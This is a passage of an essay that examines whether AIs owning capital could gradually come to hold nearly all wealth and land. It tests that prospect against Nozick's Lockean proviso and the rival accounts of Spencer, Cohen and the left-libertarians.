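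Trammell and Patel compare owners of capital that needs human workers to people who own all the oases in a desert. Water is scarce, so any one owner can earn more by digging another oasis. But if all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that they earn less in total than before. Robots that could do every job would not need human workers, so their owners could keep adding more without running short of labour. In that case, Trammell and Patel expect capital's share of income to approach 100 per cent.

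We can see the difference in a standard model of production. If K is capital, L is labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to K/L raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. Suppose capital starts with a third of all income, and capital per worker rises 100-fold. If σ is 0.5, the capital share drops to about half a per cent. If σ is 2, it rises to 83 per cent, and another 100-fold increase in capital per worker takes it to 98 per cent.

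As in Restrepo's model, workers need not be poor when the capital share is close to 100 per cent. With σ = 2, their wages keep rising, but more slowly than capital income. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that wages could be very high even after full automation.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would approach 100 per cent. He argues that this would require either human labour to become worthless or capital to grow without limit. Capital keeps growing only if new machines always earn enough to replace those that wear out and to reward their owners for waiting, a reward he puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year. If land or energy runs short, returns could fall below what is needed. Rapid progress also makes machines obsolete sooner. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics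 processors, the chips used for AI, lose 30 per cent of their value each year, so a chip must earn 40 per cent of its value in a year to give its owner a 10 per cent return.

If Albrecht is right, people without capital could still earn something. But investors would have less to live on once returns fell, especially if AIs were more patient than humans. If AIs were willing to invest for a return of 1 per cent after depreciation, they would keep building machines until returns fell to about that level. A person who kept spending 3 per cent of his wealth each year would then see it shrink by about 2 per cent a year.

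### Growing richer while owning less

Even if returns stay high, people could become much richer while owning a smaller and smaller part of the economy. Suppose that all wealth earns 10 per cent a year. Humans start with 90 per cent of the wealth and spend 3 per cent of what they own each year, so their wealth grows at 7 per cent. AIs start with the other 10 per cent and, after paying for their upkeep, reinvest everything, so theirs grows at 10 per cent. If s is the share humans start with and c is the fraction of their wealth they spend each year, their share after t years is

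1 / (1 + ((1 − s)/s) · eᶜᵗ)

With s = 0.9 and c = 0.03, this gives the following results.

| Years | Human wealth, compared with the start | AI wealth, compared with the start | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 50 | 33 | 148 | 67% |
| 100 | 1,100 | 22,000 | 31% |
| 200 | 1.2 million | 485 million | 2% |
| 300 | 1.3 billion | 11 trillion | 0.1% |

These figures assume that returns compound continuously. If they compound once a year, the human share is 36 per cent after 100 years and 3 per cent after 200.

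The 10 per cent return does not appear in the formula because people and AIs both earn it. Faster growth would make people richer sooner, but it wouldn't slow the decline in their share, which depends on how much more of their wealth they spend than the AIs do. Nobody takes anything from people, and they get richer every year. After 200 years, there could be ten times as many people, each 120,000 times as wealthy as a person was at the start.

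### What a small share can buy

A million-fold increase in wealth would let people buy far more clothes, medicine and other goods that factories can produce in larger quantities, but it might not let them buy more land, which factories can't produce. Suppose 100 equal plots come up for lease every year, and humans and AIs bid the same fraction of their wealth for them. Humans get 90 plots at the start but only about two after 200 years. By then they are 1.2 million times as rich, but total wealth and the rent per plot have both grown about 50 million-fold.

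Two per cent of the Earth's land is about a fifth of the area now used for crops. People could get more by spending more of their wealth on land. If they bid ten times as large a fraction of their wealth as the AIs did, they would get 18 of the 100 plots. But AIs would have to bid for land and energy to reinvest everything, because new factories and power stations need both.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson distinguishes absolute wealth from relative wealth. He writes that only absolute wealth matters for many purchases, but that richer rivals could outbid your descendants for homes with a sea view. He thinks modest savings and secure property rights could still keep many of those descendants alive. He adds that people would face less competition if the AIs wanted different things, such as mountain views, though farmland could be useful to both.

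Hanson predicted in a 2016 essay that ems would live in a few dense cities and leave most of the Earth to humans. He wrote that the ems "could easily buy the rest of the Earth" but would not care enough to do so, as long as their cities had energy, raw materials and cooling. Humans would then keep their land because the ems did not want it, and human wealth would do little to protect that land if the ems changed their minds.

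The problem might take a long time to appear. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources to receive a small part of world income for a long time, and nearly all of it only once solar panels and robot factories have filled the planet. Until then, rising wealth would protect investors well. Afterwards, their share would matter more, and returns would probably fall because there would be nowhere to put new machines.

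As in Korinek's model, land would protect people who already owned enough of it, so someone with a small farm might be safer than someone with a much larger fortune in shares. Living on invested capital would therefore depend partly on buying or keeping enough land and energy while these are still cheap.

### How a rentier can fail

The calculation above also assumes that people manage their money well for centuries. To live on capital forever, a person needs at least his yearly spending divided by the rate of return. If he spends $50,000 a year and earns 10 per cent, he needs $500,000. After 16 years, he would have about $1 million if he had started with $600,000, but almost nothing left if he had started with $400,000. If his living costs also rise by 6 per cent a year, perhaps because land is getting more expensive, he needs $1.25 million to start with.

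Today, someone who spends his savings can often go back to work. Without wages, neither he nor his children could rebuild them. Trammell and Patel note that heirs have often squandered family fortunes, and they think a family in a fully automated economy could essentially never recover from this. They expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital.

Small investors might also earn lower returns than large ones. The best investments may be in private companies, which usually raise money from founders, early employees and large investors. In the United States, the fraction of corporate capital held by private companies rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent in recent data. Trammell and Patel attribute this partly to the growing value of technology that companies want to keep secret. A large fund can afford to investigate such a company before investing, but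 a small saver can't.

A small difference in returns has large effects over time. Suppose humans earn 8 per cent while AIs earn 10, and everything else in the earlier example stays the same. The human share is then about 6 per cent after 100 years and 0.04 per cent after 200, although human wealth has grown 22,000-fold by then. AI could narrow the gap in returns by making it easier to pool small savings or judge the value of private companies, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap would disappear.

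People could also take too much or too little risk. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 60 per cent or lose 50 per cent. On average it gains 5 per cent, but someone who invests all their wealth each time loses a fifth of it after one gain and one loss, since 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. Someone who invests a sixth of their wealth each time gains about 0.8 per cent over the same two results. The Kelly rule picks this fraction, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone saved at the same rate and had the same opportunities, the people who invested in roughly this way would eventually own almost everything.

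AIs might be much better negotiators, too. An AI might buy an old mine for $10,000 after working out that the ore in it is worth $1 million, without lying to the seller. If people lost 2 per cent of their wealth each year in deals like this, it would be like earning 8 per cent while AIs earned 10. They could avoid most such losses by buying a broad range of shares and keeping them, but they would still depend on whoever ran the companies. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, points out that managers know far more about a company than investors with small stakes in many companies. He expects this gap to widen when the managers are AIs.

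Children would need an inheritance, since they could no longer save from wages. Large families need not be a problem while returns are high. At 7 per cent growth, a fortune becomes about eight times as large in 30 years, so a couple with four children could leave each of them about four times what each parent started with. But a child whose parents left him nothing would have no obvious way to start. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they had expected to spend before they died. If people lived much longer, their children might also wait decades for an inheritance.

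### Whether AIs would own nearly everything

Trammell and Patel mostly treat AIs as property. They conclude that the future would belong to those who start out rich, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can bind themselves and their heirs to this strategy. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that AIs could do all this better than humans. He argues that if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will end up with all of it, even if everyone respects human property. He finds it odd that Trammell and Patel discuss charitable trusts, but not AIs, as increasingly important owners of capital.

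Two of Trammell and Patel's own points support him. They think AIs may find it much easier than humans to commit to a policy, and they expect patient savers to outgrow everyone else. In a related argument, Hanson wrote in 1994 that uploads that reinvested in whatever brought the highest long-run return could pay for more copies of themselves, so over time they would replace those that spent money on luxuries. The uploads might be poor individually and still own more and more as a group.

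AIs would need some initial wealth, but Beren argues that humans could hardly prevent them from getting it. Suppose the market rent for a robot is $60 a day, and an AI can earn $100 with it. The AI can invest the remaining $40. To capture all the gains, human owners would have to act as a single monopolist and charge each AI the most it was willing to pay. The owners could not know that amount, especially in new industries that the AIs understood better.

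New industries would also shrink the share of wealth held by the owners of old ones. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the main form of capital, and aristocrats owned much of it. Beren notes that the aristocrats lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, peacefully in many countries, because most of the growth came from factories, railways and other new businesses. A modern investor can buy an index fund, which holds shares in many companies, but it usually leaves out young private firms. Some of these firms need little outside money and may never offer shares to outside investors.

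Beren guesses that existing owners receive less than half of the value created in a growing economy. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, humans receive only half of the growth they would need to keep their share of wealth constant. Their share then falls by a quarter with each doubling. After 20 doublings, the economy is a million times larger and humans are more than 3,000 times as rich as they were, but their share has fallen from 90 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, even if they spend no larger a fraction of their wealth than AIs do.

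Losing nearly all of the world's wealth might not be a disaster for humans. Zvi thinks that how much people can consume matters more than how much others own. He would gladly accept being 1,000 times as rich and never ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. Beren expects most people to live better while their share of wealth falls, although he fears they would lose control over the future.

Humans could also slow the decline by spending less of their wealth. In the earlier example, they are about 1,100 times as rich after 100 years and own 31 per cent of everything. If they then cut their yearly spending from 3 per cent of their wealth to 0.1 per cent, they would still spend about 37 times as much as at the start, and their share would fall only to about 29 per cent over the next century. This would require restraint over several generations, and it would not help much if AIs earned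 higher returns or took most of the growth in new industries.

The share of wealth humans would need to survive depends on where the AIs get their energy. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. If AIs had spread through the solar system, and all wealth consisted of claims to sunlight that cost the same everywhere, humans could buy all the light that reaches the Earth with half a billionth of total wealth. In the original example, their share would take almost 800 years to fall that low.

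But Beren expects the equipment for collecting most of the Sun's energy to take centuries to build. Until then, AIs that wanted more energy would have to get much of it on Earth. People without land would have to bid against them for food and a place to live, and after 200 years those people might have only a small part of humanity's 2 per cent to bid with.

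## Nozick's version of the Lockean proviso

People who own no land and are outbid for food have no complaint under a rule against aggression if nobody has hit, robbed or cheated them. They might have one under the Lockean proviso, Nozick's condition on taking unowned things. Almost everything people own contains something that somebody once took from nature, so a condition on the first taking could limit what owners may do centuries later.

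### Locke's original condition

The English philosopher John Locke, in the *Second Treatise* (1689), started from the belief that God gave the Earth to all people in common. He had to explain how one person could come to own part of it without everyone else's consent, since anyone who waited for that consent before eating would starve. He argued that each person owns his own labour, and that a man who gathers acorns or ploughs a field comes to own them by mixing his labour with them, provided that he leaves "enough, and as good" for other people. Locke compared such taking to drinking from a river, where one man can take a long drink without harming the next, who still has a whole river of the same water.

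Locke added that nobody may take more than he can use before it spoils. He thought both limits were easy to keep in early times, because no man could cultivate all the land or consume more than a small part of what it grew. Money later allowed larger holdings, since gold does not rot and people had agreed to value it.

AIs might not face these natural limits. Suppose an AI's machines claim one asteroid, build more machines from its metal and double their holdings every year. After 20 years they would hold more than a million asteroids. The amount an AI can use also isn't limited by how much it can eat.

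Locke also argued that enclosing land helps people who own none. He estimated that a farmed acre yields at least ten times as much as an equally rich acre of wild land, and probably closer to a hundred times. A man who lives off ten farmed acres instead of a hundred wild ones therefore, in effect, gives ninety acres to mankind.

### Two ways to leave someone worse off

Nozick finds the idea of mixing labour puzzling. He asks whether pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea would make him the owner of the sea or only waste his juice, and whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars owns the patch or the whole planet. He leaves these puzzles unsolved and focuses on how taking something affects other people. When someone takes an unowned thing, others lose the freedom to use it, but this need not harm them. If someone takes a grain of sand from the beach at Coney Island, others still have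 plenty of sand, and they might even benefit from what he does with the grain.

Land can run out, though, which creates a problem for Locke's condition. Suppose Z is the first person to find no good land left. Y took the last plot, leaving none for Z, so Y broke the condition and does not rightfully own the plot. But then X, who took the plot before that, left Y with no plot he could rightfully take, so X broke the condition too. The same argument applies to everyone back to A, the first person to claim any land, which implies that nobody has ever had a permanent right to a plot.

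Nozick blocks this argument by distinguishing two kinds of loss. Z may lose the chance to improve his life by taking something for himself, or he may lose the free use of something he used before. A stringent condition would rule out both, unless something else made up for the lost chance, while a weaker one would rule out only the loss of use. Under the weaker condition, Y did nothing wrong if Z can still graze his goats or gather wood on unowned land, so the argument doesn't reach back to A.

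Nozick bases his own proviso on the weaker condition, so people who arrive too late to claim anything have no complaint on that ground alone. Losses from competition, like the baker's, do not violate the proviso either.

Someone may even take what the proviso would otherwise forbid, as long as he compensates the people who lose by it. Suppose a herder waters his goats at an unowned spring, which is worth $500 a year to him. A newcomer may fence off the spring without the herder's consent if he pays the herder $500 a year or benefits him by as much in some other way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the test is whether others' takings leave a person worse off overall, not how much natural material remains for him to use or claim.

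The French socialist Charles Fourier argued that because civilisation deprived people of the freedom to gather, graze animals and hunt, they were owed a guaranteed minimum. Nozick thinks this goes too far, and that compensation would be due only to those, if any, who lost more from civilisation than they gained.

### Water holes, castaways and medicines

The proviso continues to apply after the first owner has taken something. Nozick reasons that if nobody may take all the drinkable water in the world, nobody may take some of it and buy the rest. He thinks this would almost never happen, because the price of the remaining water would rise as the buyer acquired more. But someone might make secret bids to all the other owners at once, and each might sell in the belief that he could easily buy more elsewhere. Or a disaster might destroy every supply except one. In such cases, the original taking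 and everything that followed together violate the proviso, even if no single step was wrong.

Nozick calls this the "historical shadow" of the proviso, and he thinks it applies to every later owner's title. Peter Vallentyne, in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, interprets it as a continuing limit on ownership. It works like a public right of way across a field, which remains when the field changes owners. Vallentyne concludes that Nozick did not need a separate rule for sales, since a buyer can get only the limited rights the seller had.

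In Nozick's main example, the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes. The same is true if there were once many others that dried up through no fault of his. Nozick adds in a note that the case would be different if the owner's water hole had survived because he took special precautions. Nozick also holds that the owner of the only island in an area may not order a castaway off it as a trespasser.

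According to Nozick, the owner's title never included a right to withhold water in these circumstances. Nozick can therefore side with the travellers without conceding that their need overrides a property right.

However, controlling something that others need to live is not enough to breach the proviso, which concerns the effects of taking things. A researcher might use common chemicals to make the only drug that treats a disease, then refuse to sell it except on his own terms. Patients may die, but he has not deprived them of anything by taking the chemicals, because they can easily get the same ones. Nozick compares him to the only surgeon who can perform a certain operation, who stays alive by eating food that anyone could obtain.

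A natural substance found in a remote place falls in between. Its discoverer deprives nobody at first, because nobody else would have found it. Over time, it becomes more likely that someone else would have, so his right to it might have to weaken, for instance through a limit on leaving it to his heirs. By the same reasoning, Nozick thinks a patent should not stop people who independently invent the same thing from using or selling it, and should last only about as long as others would have taken to invent it.

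### The baseline

To apply the proviso, we need to know what to compare a person's position with. Nozick himself asks this about the effect of appropriation on people ("no worse off than they would be how?") and says the question needs more investigation than he can give it.

Vallentyne compares a person's position with what it would be if the particular resource had stayed unowned. Josh Milburn, in *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso*, compares it with life in a world where nobody had ever appropriated anything. Suppose Ana owns no land and has an income of $10,000 a year. If a certain meadow had stayed unowned, she could also have gathered $100 worth of berries there. If nobody had ever owned any land, farming and industry would hardly have developed, and she would live on the equivalent of $800. The meadow's owner owes her $100 on Vallentyne's reading, unless he benefits her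 in some other way, whereas nobody owes her anything on Milburn's until her income falls below $800.

Milburn has good evidence for his reading. Nozick asks whether a system of permanent property worsens the position of people who find nothing left to take. He answers with a list of what private property does for people in general, such as moving resources to those who use them most efficiently and encouraging experiments. Vallentyne dismisses the reference to a system as a slip, but that would leave the list unexplained. Milburn adds that the stricter reading would condemn nearly all ownership, whereas Nozick thought free markets would satisfy his proviso.

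Milburn also uses an example from Joachim Wündisch's *Nozick's Proviso* (2013). Two people run logging businesses, and a third, tired of high timber prices, claims a forest of her own. Timber becomes cheaper and the first two earn less. They would be better off if she had left the forest alone, but it seems strange that she would owe them compensation. This example is weaker evidence, because Vallentyne could reply that Nozick already excludes losses from competition.

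The castaway is harder for Milburn to explain. She might be a rich woman of 60 who has already had a far better life than anyone could have had in a world without property. If we compared whole lives, she would have no complaint when the owner sent her back into the sea. Nozick thinks she does have a complaint, so he must be comparing her position at that moment with what it would be if nobody owned the island. Milburn seems to accept something similar when he discusses Kiribati, a country of low Pacific islands that rising seas may cover. Its people have already gained from private property, but he thinks they would have been better off without it if others left them to drown. On either reading, owners can put a person below the baseline by letting her die when their land could have kept her alive.

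Short of that, the baseline is very low. Nozick says that a society with private property produces so much more that the question of whether someone has breached the proviso arises only in a catastrophe or on something like a desert island. A worker whose pay fell by 90 per cent could still be far above the baseline.

### Underselling, asteroids and drugs

AIs could take away most people's wages without breaching this proviso. Suppose a translator earns $200 a day until AIs offer the same work for $2. He has lost his living to competition, and Nozick excludes such losses however large they are. Vallentyne points out that the proviso applies only to rights that began with someone taking an unowned thing, and does not limit self-ownership. An AI that owned itself could therefore sell its labour as cheaply as it liked. The metal and silicon in its chips came from nature, but the AI is in the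 same position as the medical researcher as long as others can easily get those materials.

If the translator can no longer buy food, he may still have a complaint against the owners of the land where he could have grown it, even if they never competed with him.

Nye (2020), in *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards*, argues that workers who lose out to automation do have a claim under a stronger Lockean proviso. Unlike Nozick's version, his requires owners to give people the opportunities they need to escape destitution, if the owners can easily do so and their holdings trace back to a taking that did not leave those people enough.

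Claiming unowned resources in space would not normally breach Nozick's proviso either. If AIs took every asteroid, people would lose the chance to claim asteroids later, but they would not lose the use of anything they use now. The stringent condition might require the AIs to leave some asteroids or compensate people, but the weaker one would not. However, asteroids resemble the substance from an out-of-the-way place, so if people would have reached them by 2200 without the AIs' help, the AIs' titles might have to shrink from then on. Somebody would also have to decide how much of a planet one robot can claim by clearing a patch of it, as in the puzzle about the astronaut on Mars.

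Sunlight is an exception. If the AIs built solar collectors that blocked the light falling on the Earth's farms, they would take away something that everybody already uses and needs to survive. This would breach the proviso even if nobody had claimed that part of space.

Suppose AIs invent a drug that people need to live, make it from common chemicals and refuse to sell it. This is almost exactly the medical researcher's case, so the AIs do not breach the proviso, even if every patient dies. Patients could still hope that someone else would invent the drug independently and sell it to them. Limiting the length of the AIs' patent would help only if people would soon have discovered the drug themselves. If that would have taken them 50 years, the patent could last 50 years, and most of the patients would die before it expired.

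The verdict would change if the AIs made the drug from a rare plant and had bought up every specimen, because they would have taken the material too. An AI that invents a way to make food from air and electricity is allowed to keep the method to itself, but that verdict could also change if people needed the food only because AIs had taken the farmland.

### Buying up the farmland

Suppose 1,000 AIs each buy farmland at market prices, without consulting one another, until together they own 99 per cent of it. They cover their land with solar panels. Every seller was willing, and most have spent the money. The remaining farmland produces so little food that people without property cannot afford to eat.

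These AIs breach the proviso because they did not make the land, and the people now starving could have lived off it if nobody had owned it. Nozick does not let an owner get around the proviso by purchase, so the AIs cannot rightfully buy up later what they could not rightfully have taken at the beginning. Each AI owns only about a thousandth of the land, but that does not excuse it, because Nozick forbids an owner to use his holding to push others below their baseline, whether "in coordination with others or independently of them".

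That phrase can be read more narrowly, with "independently" describing an owner who does all the damage by himself. Each of the 1,000 AIs could then argue that people would be almost as hungry if it alone had bought nothing. But this reading would defeat the purpose of the proviso. If a thousand people each owned one of the thousand water holes in a desert, they could all separately refuse to sell and let every traveller die without any of them breaking the rule. Nozick attributes a breach to the combined effect of the original taking and all later transfers and actions, which fits the broader reading better.

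Milburn explains who would have to pay. In his example, Smith's and Jones's holdings together leave Adams worse off than he would be without any appropriation, although neither holding would do so alone. Compensating him would take £10,000, and the fairest solution is for Smith and Jones to pay £5,000 each. However, Adams has no complaint once he has the money, even if only one of them or a stranger paid it. If nobody pays, both holdings are unjust.

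If a million landless people each fell $1,000 a year below the baseline, the AIs could compensate them for $1 billion a year, or $1 million per AI. They could also supply food directly, or let people farm some of the land. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation of Nozick, owners must compensate people but need not surrender what they justly acquired, so the AIs could keep the land. Like the man whose precautions kept his water hole from drying up, an AI that had made a desert fertile could argue that it owed less than the others, or nothing, because its land would have fed nobody without its work.

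The people who sold the land have a more doubtful complaint than those who never had any, because the price they received might count as compensation, even if they later wasted it. Their grandchildren, who received neither the land nor the money, can make the same complaint as anyone else born without property.

### Buyers who do not eat

Nozick believed that a free market would not in fact breach the proviso, and he described this as an empirical claim about history. His belief rests on the ideas that private property makes a society far more productive and that buying up all of something scarce gets harder as its price rises.

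Rising prices would stop a single buyer with a limited budget, but they would be less of an obstacle to thousands of AIs that together owned most of the world's wealth. They also protect only people who have land to sell. For everyone else, higher land prices help make food unaffordable.

The argument from productivity has a similar weakness. In Locke's example, the farmer gives ninety acres back to mankind because ten are enough to feed him. If he farms all hundred, he grows more than he can eat and has to sell the rest to other people. An AI with a use for all the electricity it can get might cover all hundred acres with solar panels and grow nothing. The economy's total output could rise, because the panels earned more than wheat, while less food reached the market.

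Nozick also says private property benefits an unpopular person by letting him look for work with many employers, instead of having to persuade one person or small group to hire him. But this is little help when AIs will do the same work for less than it costs to feed him.

However, the baseline is so low that people might stay above it anyway. AIs could become so productive that feeding everyone would cost them almost nothing, or they could increase crop yields until a small fraction of today's farmland was enough. As long as landless people had some income, AI landowners might compete to sell them food, as human landowners do now.

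Nozick's claim could therefore remain true for a long time in an economy full of AIs, but his reasons no longer guarantee that it will. Human landowners have usually needed workers and customers, so some of their gains have gone to people without land. AI landowners might need neither. If they wanted most of the land for other purposes, and the landless had nothing to offer them, people could fall below the baseline through market exchange, without any natural disaster.

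Nozick suggested estimating how much depends on the choice of baseline by measuring the share of all income that comes from raw materials and unimproved land. That share is low today, but Trammell and Patel expect it to grow eventually to nearly all income. If it does, the choice of baseline will matter far more than it did in 1974.

Milburn's argument about animals could also apply to people in such an economy. He argues that most wild animals gain nothing from private property. If they have rights, any taking that harms them breaches the proviso, because they get no benefits to offset the harm. People have gained so much from property that the proviso has rarely mattered to them. But if those gains stopped reaching landless people, a much smaller harm would breach it.

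This would also give Nozick's minimal state more to do. He expected the proviso to provide little opportunity for state action because he thought markets would satisfy it. If they did not, courts would have to hear landless people's claims against landowners, and enforcing those claims might closely resemble taxing land to pay for food.

In *Forcing Nozick Beyond the Minimal State*, Blincoe argues that Nozick must either accept taxes that guarantee people a compensating level of welfare or admit that his theory cannot satisfy the proviso. He thinks that when libertarians judge how the poor are doing, they give too much weight to material goods and too little to things like self-mastery. If he is right, people who live on rations from AI landlords might eat better than they would in a world without property and still be worse off overall. Jan Narveson, a libertarian philosopher, rejects Blincoe's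 argument in *Would-Be Farmer John and the Welfare State*, partly because he disagrees about how to set the level of welfare that people could claim.

### Who could make a claim

Claims under the proviso belong to individual people, so the proviso does not protect the size of the human population. If couples have fewer children because land is expensive, the children they never have are not made worse off. But a child born without land has a claim of his own.

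It is less clear how many of the people alive now could make one. Locke estimated that wild land yields between a tenth and a hundredth as much as farmed land. At that rate, the land that feeds about 8 billion people today would feed between 80 million and 800 million if it were wild. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Nozick's baseline might be how well off a person would be if all natural resources now returned to the common. Under that baseline, most people might starve, and AI landowners could then let them starve without leaving them any worse off.

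The encyclopedia's other suggestion is to ask how well off the person would have been if those resources had always stayed in common. This comparison favors the landless more, but without property, history would have gone so differently that nobody alive today would have been born. Milburn proposes comparing each person with someone sufficiently similar in that other world. Every landless person who could have survived as a forager would then have a claim, even though foraging could never have supported them all at once. The AIs might therefore owe people far more food than the wild land could have supplied.

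Even this version would leave some people unprotected. Someone with type 1 diabetes needs insulin, and in a world without property she would probably have died young. If AI landowners let her starve at 40, they may not have left her worse off than she would have been in that world. Vallentyne's baseline would protect her better, because it changes only who owns the particular fields, so the insulin factory would still exist.

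AIs that had rights but no property might also want to make claims under the proviso, and AIs can copy themselves in enormous numbers. Their claims would probably fail under Milburn's version. He discusses a hen that breeders have changed so much that no similar bird could exist in a world without property, and he concludes that the proviso cannot protect her. An AI that needs chips and power stations could not exist in such a world either.

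A healthy person without land would have the strongest claim under the proviso. If AIs owned the land he could have lived on, the proviso would come close to guaranteeing his survival, though perhaps only at a forager's standard of living. AIs rich enough to buy nearly all the farmland could probably meet that obligation with a tiny part of their income, and they could then keep the rest.

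## Other accounts of what the first owners owe to everyone else

Nozick's proviso might entitle a landless person to no more than a forager's living, however rich the AIs that owned the land became. Other philosophers have asked more of the first owners, and a few have asked nothing. Today most people without land can live on their wages, so they have little reason to care who is right. If AIs took those wages away, whether landless people had enough to eat could depend on what the owners owed them.

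### Spencer's trespassers

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer denied that anyone can own land in his 1851 chapter *The Right to the Use of the Earth*. He began with a law of equal freedom, under which each person may do whatever he wants as long as he does not infringe the equal freedom of anyone else. If one man may own a piece of the Earth's surface, others may own other pieces, and private owners could eventually hold all of it. Everyone else would then be a trespasser, with "no room for the soles of their feet", and the owners could justly expel them from the planet. Spencer concluded that private ownership of land violates the law of equal freedom, because people who need permission to stand somewhere are less free than those who grant it.

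Spencer wanted the public to become the only landlord and lease land to farmers. He compared a settler who clears a forest to someone who repairs an empty house before its heir turns up. The heir must pay for the repairs but still gets the house. Likewise, the settler has a claim to the value he added but not to the land. Under this scheme, an AI could own its solar panels but would have to rent the land beneath them. By 1891, however, Spencer was defending a form of private landholding under the state's ultimate authority.

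Spencer had at first tried to base equal freedom on the greatest happiness, which he thought required people to exercise their abilities fully. The philosopher Hillel Steiner (1982), in *Land, Liberty and the Early Herbert Spencer*, points out that this could justify unequal freedom instead. If some people needed enormous room to exercise their abilities, total happiness might be greatest when they had all the room and everyone else had none. By this reasoning, an AI that could use the whole Earth might have a claim to all of it. Steiner prefers Spencer's later argument that people have similar claims to act freely, but the world is too small for all of them to do so without limit, so the limits should fall on everyone equally.

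Thomas Hodgskin replied in his *Economist* review of Spencer's book that many people, including fishermen, seamen and waggoners, live without using land (quoted in Smith, *Herbert Spencer, Henry George, and the Land Question, Part 6*). He added that more people can make a living when land is private. But his landless people all survive by working, and AIs could do their jobs too.

The libertarian philosopher Roderick Long says in *Spencer, Hodgskin, and Land Rights* (Liberty and Power, 2012) that Hodgskin missed the point of Spencer's objection. A waggoner needs permission to cross other people's land, and a seaman needs someone's trees to build a ship. Saying that landowners would never expel everyone doesn't help either, because Spencer was objecting to a principle that would entitle them to do it.

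Long thinks the owners of the whole Earth would not be entitled to drive the landless into the sea, because there are limits to the harm a person may inflict in enforcing a right. For example, I may not cut you open to recover a diamond ring you swallowed, or push you into the path of a truck to get you off my lawn. He thinks the harm must be proportionate whenever anyone enforces a right, not only in emergencies.

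Smith calls this a plausible solution, or at least a partial one. It would let a landless person stay where he was, but it would not obviously let him eat what grew there. Smith also discusses Robert Flint, who argued in 1895 that nobody has an absolute right to land, so a government could limit landowners' rights enough to prevent mass evictions. Smith expects most hard-core libertarians to dislike that answer, since it relies on the state.

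### Cohen's two farmers

Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, asks why Nozick compares a person's position only with what it would have been if everyone could still use the resource. He aims this criticism at libertarians without challenging their belief in self-ownership.

Suppose A and B live off land that nobody owns, and each gets 10 bushels of wheat a year. A then takes so much of the land that B cannot live off the rest. He offers B a job, organises the work better and raises the total harvest to 30 bushels. He pays B 12 and keeps 18. Cohen uses letters for these amounts, and the numbers here are examples.

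| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns the land | 10 | 10 |
| A takes the land | 18 | 12 |
| B takes it and organises as well as A | 12 | 18 |
| B takes it and organises better than A | 19 | 23 |
| B takes it but cannot organise | 10 | 10 |

A passes Nozick's test, because B has two bushels more than before. But if B is just as good an organiser, he could have had 18 bushels by taking the land first. Perhaps he held back out of consideration for A. Cohen asks why A should profit from being more ruthless. If B is the better organiser, both would be better off with B in charge, but Nozick's test still allows A to keep him off the land.

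A might not even be useful as an organiser. He could take the land and pay B 12 bushels to plan the work and do his share of it, and B would accept because he would otherwise starve. A's only contribution would then be taking the land. *The Problem of Property* makes a related objection, that Nozick's proviso gives workers nothing for their claim to the land, just as B's 12 bushels here are only pay for his work.

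Cohen also distinguishes two ways people might share the land at the start. Under common ownership, as he uses the term, nobody owns it and each person may use it as long as they don't get in the other's way. Under joint ownership, A and B own it together, so A may not fence any of it off unless B agrees. B could then reject an offer of 12 bushels and hold out for 15. Cohen objects that Nozick assumes without argument that the world starts out unowned.

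The difference grows if A is an AI that doesn't need B's labour. Suppose its machines harvest 100 bushels from all the land and use up 40 in upkeep, leaving 60. Nozick's proviso would require A to make up the 10 bushels B used to grow, and A could keep the other 50. Under joint ownership, B could refuse to let the machines in until A offered him more. A would gain from any deal that left it more than the 10 bushels it would get without one, so B could bargain for anything between 10 and 50.

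Cohen admits that no economic system would pass if we turned his criticism into a new proviso. Property would have to leave everyone at least as well off as under every reasonable alternative, and somebody would always have done better under some other arrangement. He suggests that people who want to protect individuals could turn instead to John Rawls's difference principle. A system satisfies this principle only if its worst-off people are no worse off than the worst-off people under any alternative would be, even if those are different people.

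Joint ownership, as Cohen also recognises, leaves self-ownership with little value, because people can do almost nothing without using some part of the world. If B needs A's consent to plant a seed, it hardly matters that B owns his hands. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition* argues that joint ownership makes self-ownership empty in every case, whereas private property does so only in Cohen's peculiar case, where there are two people and one owns everything.

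This is a fair reply for an economy where many landowners need workers, because someone who dislikes one owner's terms can go to another. It is weaker if AIs own nearly all the land and don't need workers, since a person could then ask a thousand owners for a job and still be in B's position. But joint ownership would also be dangerous for people if AIs were among the owners, because any AI could then forbid a human to plant a field.

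### Equal shares of the Earth

Left-libertarians accept self-ownership but hold that everyone has an equal claim to natural resources. Most of them would let a person fence off a field without asking anyone, as long as he compensates people left with less than an equal share. In *Capitalism, justice and equal starts*, Steiner (1987) derives both self-ownership and the equal share from a principle of equal liberty. He suggests that each person could receive the share as a single payment on coming of age.

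Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, propose an "Egalitarian Proviso" under which you may use or appropriate an unowned thing if and only if everyone this adversely affects is left with at least an equally valuable opportunity to use natural resources over a lifetime. The shares must have equal value, but they need not contain the same things. Someone who uses more than their share of oil can compensate by using less water or leaving others a factory.

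The condition covers use as well as ownership. Steiner and Vallentyne imagine people who claim no property but destroy forests and pollute on a massive scale. A proviso that covered only taking things would not restrict these people, since they have taken nothing. Nor would it restrict AIs that ruined the air or the sea without claiming to own them.

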